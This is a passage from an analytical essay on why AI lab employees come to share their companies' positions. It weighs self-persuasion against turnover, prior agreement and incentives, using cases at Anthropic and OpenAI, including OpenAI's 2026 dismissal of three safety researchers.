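The finding about choice matters too, because a spokesperson has to defend the company while a researcher usually volunteers. If free choice increased the effect, the researcher would be more likely to persuade themselves. The replication doesn't support this, though critics pointed out that even the students without a choice had felt moderately free to refuse. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that such participants had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, yet the researchers had interpreted those results as supporting the theory. Sleegers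 and colleagues agreed that failing to replicate one method doesn't disprove dissonance theory as a whole.

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses longer commitments such as military conscription and fraternity hazing. These are more like spending years at a company than writing a short essay is, but conscripts don't normally have to defend the army in public.

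The experiment also had two advantages over any study of public statements. Most of the participating laboratories had asked students for their opinion at least a week beforehand, and researchers could compare students who argued for the fee increase with a group who hadn't. For AI lab staff, there is often no record of their earlier opinion, and nobody has assembled a comparison group.

### What each explanation would look like

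| Explanation | When agreement should appear | Wording | If the policy changes or the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-persuasion | Gradually, once the person starts defending the policy | Their own arguments, with growing confidence | They go on defending the old policy, and keep their view for some time after leaving |
| Agreement before joining | Before their first day | Reasons found in their earlier work | They keep their view, even against the company |
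| Departure of dissenters | After resignations, dismissals and hiring | Individuals sound the same, but objections become rarer | Supporters of the old policy leave; former staff repeat what they said inside |
| Learning from evidence | Soon after an event or result, among outsiders too | They cite the evidence | They keep their view until new evidence appears |
| Financial interest | When they receive shares or expect to | They avoid points that could cost the company money | They follow the company, and speak more freely after selling |
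| Limits on what staff may say | On joining, or when a rule tightens | Close to the official text, with some subjects missing | Their statements switch at once; criticism follows soon after they leave, unless an agreement still binds them |

Researchers can rarely use timing to tell these explanations apart, because a new employee may get shares, a confidentiality agreement and a new set of colleagues in the same week. Self-persuasion would be easier to detect if two people joined together and only one of them gave interviews defending the release policy. If self-persuasion occurs, that person should become more convinced of the policy than the other.

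Shared wording can also mislead about who influenced whom. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, says that Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" for the idea behind the employees' petition. By November 2026 OpenAI was using the word to describe its own policy. Someone who heard an OpenAI employee use it that month might assume that it came from the company, although the company had apparently picked it up from an employee.

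A change of policy is more informative, because people who have persuaded themselves should go on defending the old one.

### A workforce in which nobody changes their mind

Hiring can add to the effect of departures shown in the earlier example of 200 employees. In a second invented example, a lab has 100 employees, 50 of whom agree with its release policy. Over a few years, five who agree and 25 who disagree leave. The lab then hires 40 people, 32 of whom agree.

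| | Agree | Disagree | Total | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| After 30 people leave | 45 | 25 | 70 | 64% |
| After 40 people join | 77 | 33 | 110 | 70% |

Agreement has risen by 20 percentage points, though nobody has changed their mind. Without turnover, the lab would have had to persuade 20 of its 50 sceptics to get the same rise. A journalist who interviewed one sample of staff at the start and another at the end could easily conclude that the lab had changed people's minds. Interviewing the same people twice would show no change, because the same 45 of the 70 who stayed agreed both times.

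Departures account for most of the rise in agreement here. That may be true of OpenAI, where many safety staff left in 2024, but departures probably explain less at Anthropic. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic and that it selects for altruistic employees. If he is right, agreement there would have to come mainly from hiring people who already share the company's premise.

### Which explanations fit the known cases

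Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause is the closest thing to a test of whether people persuade themselves by defending a policy. Evan Hubinger had defended the commitment against critics in 2023, and Holden Karnofsky had publicly favoured conditional pauses since that year. Yet Hubinger accepted the change, and Karnofsky led the work on it. If arguing for a position made people hold it firmly, both should have resisted.

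They may have persuaded themselves of something broader, such as that Anthropic can be trusted to do the right thing, and this belief would survive any change of policy. But self-persuasion would then be almost impossible to test, because holding on to a policy and giving it up would both count as evidence for it. Sleegers and colleagues make a similar complaint about dissonance research, where explanations added after a failed experiment can make a theory impossible to refute.

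Financial interest or limits on speech would also lead staff to follow the company's position, but neither explains Karnofsky's and Hubinger's statements very well. Karnofsky publicly rejected Anthropic's official reason for the change, and Hubinger later said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Karnofsky already had a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife when he favoured a worldwide pause in 2023, so that interest alone can't explain why his position changed. Joining the company may have given him more to lose, but it also gave him experience of how the policy worked in practice, which he cited. Learning from evidence, financial interest and some self-persuasion all remain possible explanations in his case.

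Miles Brundage's case is easier to interpret. He kept describing GPT-2's staged release the same way after he had left OpenAI and the company had changed its account. If he had only been obeying the company's rules or protecting its value, he would have had little reason to correct the new account in public. He had recommended similar caution before he joined, so the simpler explanation is that he already agreed with the policy. Self-persuasion could also explain his persistence, since he had defended the release from the first day.

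Evidence such as the attack on Hugging Face probably explains much of the turn toward slowing down in 2026. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who are among the most practised defenders of their companies' policies, both endorsed pacing in September. If defending a policy strongly reinforced the defender's belief in it, we would expect them to be among the last to change.

But the same events didn't convince Nvidia's Jensen Huang or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who still wanted to move at full speed, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Both run companies that could lose a lot from a slowdown, but so do Altman and Amodei. Financial interest therefore doesn't reliably predict who changed their mind, especially as rules that bind every company might benefit the companies already ahead.

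Shaya Zarkesh describes his own motivated reasoning but doesn't describe defending Anthropic in public, so his account is better evidence that working at a company can bias a person than that advocacy does. He also writes that he became more convinced of some of his reservations during three months of conversations about them. New information may have convinced him, but so may the arguing, which can persuade critics as easily as defenders.

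Several departures are consistent with staff having held back criticism because their speech was limited. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities as soon as he left, and William Saunders testified against the company four months after it stopped requiring departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The public evidence would be the same if their disagreement had grown until they resigned. Only private messages or internal memos from before they left could show which explanation is right.

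People who disagree have also been leaving. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, noted that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and David Robinson from OpenAI within about a month, and that OpenAI had dismissed three other researchers.

Staff may also change their company's position. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that objections and resignations have achieved a lot for the effort involved, partly because companies fear that their employees will come to see them as the bad guys. If a company gives way for this reason, its staff will appear to have adopted its position when the company has actually moved toward theirs. Staff can have this influence from inside the company only if they can object without losing their jobs.

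### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. All three worked on safety or alignment and had posted on X in September to urge a slowdown or warn about risks, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that cited CNBC. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%.

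The fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, former chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

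OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described in their letter. It wrote that "we have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". It did not say what the further breach was, because it said it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

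The researchers deny leaking confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Each of them gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and "talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
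- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid model designs whose reasoning people can't read. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

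The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to how she used it.

Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees, including the chief scientist, signed the July letter on pacing. OpenAI evidently didn't dismiss them all, which counts against the simplest version of Balesni's claim. But the three had also worked closely with outsiders and pressed for limits on model designs that might have reduced performance. A company can tolerate criticism in general and still enforce its secrecy rules most strictly against the critics who cause it the most trouble. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI did this. OpenAI may have a good reason that it can't disclose,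 but outsiders can't check this from its statements so far.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in 2024 that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. According to thezvi, Aschenbrenner says the stated reason was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board.

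The three researchers are also unusual because they made statements before, during and after their time at OpenAI. In 2025, before Korbak and Balesni joined the company and Wang returned to it, all three worked on a paper that urged AI developers to preserve people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. They argued for the same thing as employees and again after their dismissal. This fits the explanation that they already agreed before joining much better than the explanation that they persuaded themselves. It isn't evidence that they resisted the official framing, because OpenAI said it agreed with them about monitoring.

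Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other staff more careful. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. thezvi noticed that nobody then at OpenAI had commented publicly on the case. They may have kept quiet out of fear, on legal advice, or because they knew facts that made the decision look reasonable. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, since staff who don't know what is allowed will probably do much less than the rules permit.

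*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Citing *The New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

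The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators, but it didn't stop. Besides the four agreements it signed in November, it planned further assessments inside the company, ITPro reported.

If OpenAI's employees have become more cautious, they should now be criticising the company less in public than people who recently left similar jobs there. From October 2026 onward, their statements would also move closer to the official framing, whether or not anyone had changed their mind.
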